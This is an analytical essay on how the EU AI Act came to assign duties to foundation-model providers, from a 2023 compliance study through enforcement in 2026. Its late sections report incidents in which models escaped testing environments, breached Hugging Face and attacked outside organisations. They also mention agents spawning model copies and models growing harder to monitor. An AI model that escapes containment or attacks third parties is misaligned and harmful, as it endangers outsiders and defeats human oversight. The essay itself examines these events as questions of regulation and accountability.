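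Tech Brew (2023) reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21. Anthropic, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs each received less than a quarter of the available points. Open developers generally did well on data and computing, where EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20. Companies that controlled access did better on deployment, where Google scored 11 out of 12.

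Many providers listed risks, but few disclosed what they had done about them or how well it had worked. None of the ten providers explained why its remaining risks could not be mitigated, although the draft required this. In Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), Klyman called the lack of disclosure about how well mitigations worked the most concerning finding, because it left outsiders unable to tell how risky some models were.

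These scores measure what companies published, which is only part of compliance. Much of the documentation required by Article 28b was intended for downstream providers and authorities, so a company could have tested its model thoroughly, published little and scored badly. However, Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out some of the most substantive requirements, and warned that their scores therefore underestimated the difficulty of complying with all 22. They also wrote the scoring criteria themselves, since the draft did not specify how to interpret the duties.

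"Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?" concluded that providers could feasibly comply with the Parliament's requirements. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48, so at least one of the two already did well on most requirements. This is weaker evidence that a single company could do well on all of them, because an open developer gives up control over deployment and a closed one has commercial reasons to keep its data secret.

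The study describes companies' practices in June 2023, and both the practices and the law have since changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities launched that October, covers later years. It scores companies on its own 100 indicators, so its results are not directly comparable with the study's. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found an average of about 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

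Part of the fall since 2024 may come from the team's changes to the indicators, several of which became stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also stopped publishing information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which makes it hard for a downstream provider to judge the published results.

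## Whether a provider can foresee downstream uses, and how the 2023 agreement dealt with the question

The Council and the Parliament both wanted to impose duties on companies whose customers decide what a model is for. Industry associations objected that these companies could not know enough to comply, and in November 2023 three large member states made a similar objection. Opponents of this view replied that the companies could know enough, or that their most important duties did not require such knowledge.

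### The case against duties for model companies

On 27 September 2022, while Czechia was revising Article 4b, ten industry associations urged the EU institutions to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. BSA (2022), a trade association of software companies, led the statement. The associations warned that including general-purpose AI would overturn the risk-based approach, harm open-source development, slow the adoption of AI and place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI.

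That last objection concerns foresight, because a company cannot test for a use it does not know about. If a customer later found a high-risk use, the company would presumably have to revisit decisions made before training. But calling the technology "low-risk AI" assumes the point in dispute. A language model that has learned a bias towards men's CVs has that bias before any recruiter signs up. Industry groups repeated their case in letters in autumn 2023. One was covered in Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023), and others came from DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and from DOT Europe with five more associations.

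The governments' intervention mattered more, because the Council could not easily agree to a law that France, Germany and Italy all opposed. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023, before the trilogue planned for 6 December. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the ...". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and rejected stricter rules for a top tier of models.

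The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. It could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards, but no sanctions would apply at first. Lawmakers could add sanctions later, but only after an impact assessment and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches. For some years, a developer could therefore have ignored the mandatory rules with few consequences beyond bad publicity.

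The paper, which Agence Europe called a U-turn, was a smaller change than it looks, because the Council's general approach had also regulated systems rather than models. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave competition as a reason, saying that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play "in the top AI league", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes him. The governments did not argue that developers were unable to foresee uses. The model card fits poorly with the paper's premise, because if all the risk lay in the application, there would be little reason to study the model for bias or to secure it against abuse.

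### The case for duties

In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), written for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee on 24 May 2023, Catelijne Muller of the AI policy organisation ALLAI proposed a test taken from product-safety law. A general-purpose system should count as high-risk if its provider could reasonably foresee its use as a high-risk system or as part of one. Uses that nobody could reasonably foresee would not count. The Council's "may be used" test in Article 4b was similar, but Muller wanted the Act's existing high-risk requirements to apply without waiting for the Commission to adapt them.

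Muller also addressed the objection that customers often retrain a model before using it in a new field. The Act's data rules already allowed a provider to identify gaps in its data and explain how to fill them, so the provider could take responsibility for the core model and warn customers about the rest. In a preliminary review of the high-risk requirements, she found only a few elements that would be difficult to meet without knowing how the model would be used. Only the model's provider could meet some of the others, because they had to be built into the system.

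Muller acknowledged that her review did not consider whether anyone could meet the requirements at all. She also accepted that general-purpose systems might always have to comply, even when customers used them for low-risk tasks. This concession partly supports the industry associations, because such a test would no longer separate high-risk uses from low-risk ones. Muller argued that compliance would make the models better and more trustworthy in general.

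In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued in the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that developers should have to carry out due diligence before release, whether or not they could foresee the eventual uses. The brief conceded that it may be difficult for anyone to imagine every use. But models can produce hate speech, and can memorise and reproduce phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, whatever product a customer builds. The AI Now Institute, which helped lead the work and reported more than 50 signatories, described these as risks that "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", meaning by the companies that build products on the model.

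This is too strong as a generalisation, since the software firm with the CV-ranking tool may be able to reduce a bias by changing its instructions or filtering the results, even though it cannot retrain the original model. Gebru and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the exception in Article 4c. They compared a provider's exclusion of high-risk uses to a privacy notice, which companies publish and few people read, and warned that it would discourage developers from examining their models at all.

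### What a provider can know

The two sides often seemed to disagree about what a provider could foresee when they were discussing different kinds of knowledge. It is hard to predict what a particular customer will build, but much easier to predict the kinds of use a model will have. A developer can also measure some properties of the model without predicting any use.

The industry's objection is strongest for particular deployments. A model provider cannot know before release that one software firm will sell a CV-ranking tool to an employer who interviews only the top ten applicants. Advocates of regulation largely accepted this. A civil-society letter published by Open Future (2022) called for duties on model providers, but for users to handle requirements specific to a high-risk use, such as human oversight and further accuracy tests, especially if the provider could not reasonably have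 foreseen that use.

A provider that serves its model online can still learn about deployments after release, but one that publishes the model for download mostly cannot. Wan and colleagues found secrecy about use after release, so outsiders have little evidence of how much providers learn. The EU's regulator has started to ask companies about this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October 2026 that its requests to companies covered "monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

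Muller's argument concerns kinds of use, and here the industry's objection is weak. Annex III is a public list, so a developer can easily anticipate recruitment, and Gebru and colleagues were already using CV screening as an example in 2023. But a developer who knows that someone will rank CVs still may not know which jobs, applicants or countries are involved. Knowing the kind of use is therefore enough to decide whether a company should have duties, but often not enough to decide what data or level of accuracy is appropriate. Uses that are not on any list are also harder to anticipate.

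Gebru and colleagues argue mainly that a developer can test whether its model reproduces personal data or writes worse references for women without knowing who the customers will be. Even the industry accepted part of this argument. DOT Europe and its co-signatories wanted the Act to ensure that model providers shared information about capabilities and limitations with the businesses using their models.

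It is less certain how well such measurements predict harm. Gebru and colleagues warned that no stable standard of evaluation existed. A facial-recognition model may score well on a whole test set but much worse for racial minorities, and biases differ between countries and applications. Muller noted that OpenAI had found GPT-4 ineffective at "autonomous replication" in preliminary tests. Within weeks, outside programmers had built AutoGPT and BabyAGI on top of it. These programs pursued a goal by generating further tasks, and BabyAGI started several copies of GPT-4 to work on subtasks. Muller called this a form of replication. That stretches the word, but the example shows that developers can combine a model with tools and produce behaviour that a test of the model alone might miss.

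Two incidents from summer 2026 complicate both sides' arguments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. No downstream company had chosen a harmful application in either case, which counts against the claim that the risks lie only in applications. But the developers ran these tests themselves and evidently did not expect the models to attack outsiders. If a company can misjudge its model in a setting it controls, its test results are an unreliable basis for predicting what the model will do in thousands of products, though a few incidents cannot show how often such predictions fail.

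### The presidency's compromise of November 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, had to reconcile the Council's Article 4b with the Parliament's Article 28b while three member states opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a note of 28 November, Spain proposed duties for providers of all "general-purpose AI models", a new term for roughly what the Parliament had called foundation models, and further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk".

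Every provider would have had to evaluate its model using standardised methods, keep technical documentation and give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers would also have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content, and would have had to mark generated content so that software could detect it. Most of this depends on facts the developer already has or can measure. The documentation would have had to list the tasks the model was "intended to perform" and the types of system the model could go into, but not each high-risk use.

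The extra duties in Article D of the draft covered the most capable or widely used models. Their providers would have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the use of the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The presidency proposed two numerical thresholds for deciding which models belonged in this group:

- Training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, would create a presumption that the model had "high-impact capabilities".
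- Availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would create a presumption that the model had a significant impact on the internal market.

A provider would have had two weeks to notify the Commission after its model met either criterion, and could have argued that the model exceptionally posed no systemic risk. The Commission could also have designated other models, for instance after an alert from a scientific panel, and updated both figures through implementing acts. The figures were still proposals for the negotiators to discuss. They offered a neat way around the dispute over foresight, because a company can count operations and customers without predicting how people will use its model. But neither figure measures danger, and a model trained with less computing power can still be harmful. DOT Europe and its co-signatories had complained the day before about criteria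 that were "not clearly linked to the level of risk".

The presidency's draft also treated unpredictability, the industry associations' main argument for sparing the developer, as a reason to regulate. In defining a model with systemic risk, it stated that such a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" at the time of development and release, and "may therefore raise systemic risks". This reasoning makes sense if the duty is to investigate, limit access and watch for incidents, but it would be unfair to fine a company merely for failing to predict something unpredictable.

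The presidency kept a test based on use for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots. If deployers could use a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, Article Z required its provider to name the possible high-risk uses in the instructions and to meet requirements that the Commission would adapt later. The presidency added in a footnote that a provider who wanted to exclude such uses should supply technical means of preventing them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. The provider of the chatbot into which a recruiter pastes fifty CVs would have had to list recruitment as a possible use or try to block it, whereas under Article 4c a sentence in the instructions might have been enough to exclude that use.

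France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. Providers could have demonstrated compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, and those that did not follow it would have had to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Another footnote promised a recital on model cards. But the law itself would have imposed the duties, including a second tier that the three governments had expressly opposed.

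### What the final Act kept

The negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, and the final Act has the same basic structure. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* places the transparency and copyright duties for providers of all general-purpose models in Article 53, and the additional duties for models with systemic risk in Article 55. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content as the duties of every provider. The list does not include the presidency's proposed general duty to evaluate models, although evaluation was the task that depended least on knowing a model's uses.

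The definition of systemic risk changed too. As quoted in the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, it covers risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities that can spread "at scale across the value chain". These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely available or because of its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society or on people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The definition no longer mentions outputs that nobody may know or understand, and it again refers to reasonable foreseeability. In 2021, providers of high-risk systems had to foresee misuse of a product with a stated purpose, whereas the final definition refers to effects on society, which a provider can consider without identifying a customer or a product.

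The company whose model runs the CV-ranking tool now has duties from the moment it places the model on the EU market, whether or not it advertises the model for recruitment. It must give the software firm documentation. The duties the Commission lists for every provider do not include comparing how the model ranks men's and women's CVs, so the software firm will often remain responsible for that test. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must also address large-scale harms, including threats to fundamental rights, and a bias that spread through many recruitment tools could plausibly qualify.

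The model company's duties have also become enforceable early. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a November 2025 Commission proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, without directly affecting enforcement against general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty of certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights now applies from 2 December 2027. If the software firm's duties follow the same timetable, the EU will enforce rules against the model company for more than a year before it can enforce the high-risk rules against the firm, to which the Commission's 2021 proposal had given nearly all the duties.

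### The Code of Practice and enforcement in 2026

The 2025 Code of Practice turns the duties into commitments that providers can sign. In its transparency chapter, reproduced in *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to supply documentation to downstream providers and, on request, to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The AI Office may request these documents on behalf of a national authority that needs to assess a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority examining the CV-ranking tool could therefore obtain information that the software firm never had.

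The Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Under the presidency's draft, codes were to identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out how to assess them, taking account of their severity, probability and how they might emerge along the value chain. The Commission now describes the risks as broad harms, including cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A provider that starts from such a list has to ask whether its model could contribute to a cyberattack, for instance, but does not have to guess which customer might carry one out.

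The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report a model company, which would help a software firm that could not get the documentation it needed.

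Its capacity to check the answers is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification matters more under the final Act than it would have in 2021, because computing power and test results are now among the grounds for treating a model as more or less dangerous.

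The summer's incidents are the first serious test of the rules. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews reporting. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

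It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.
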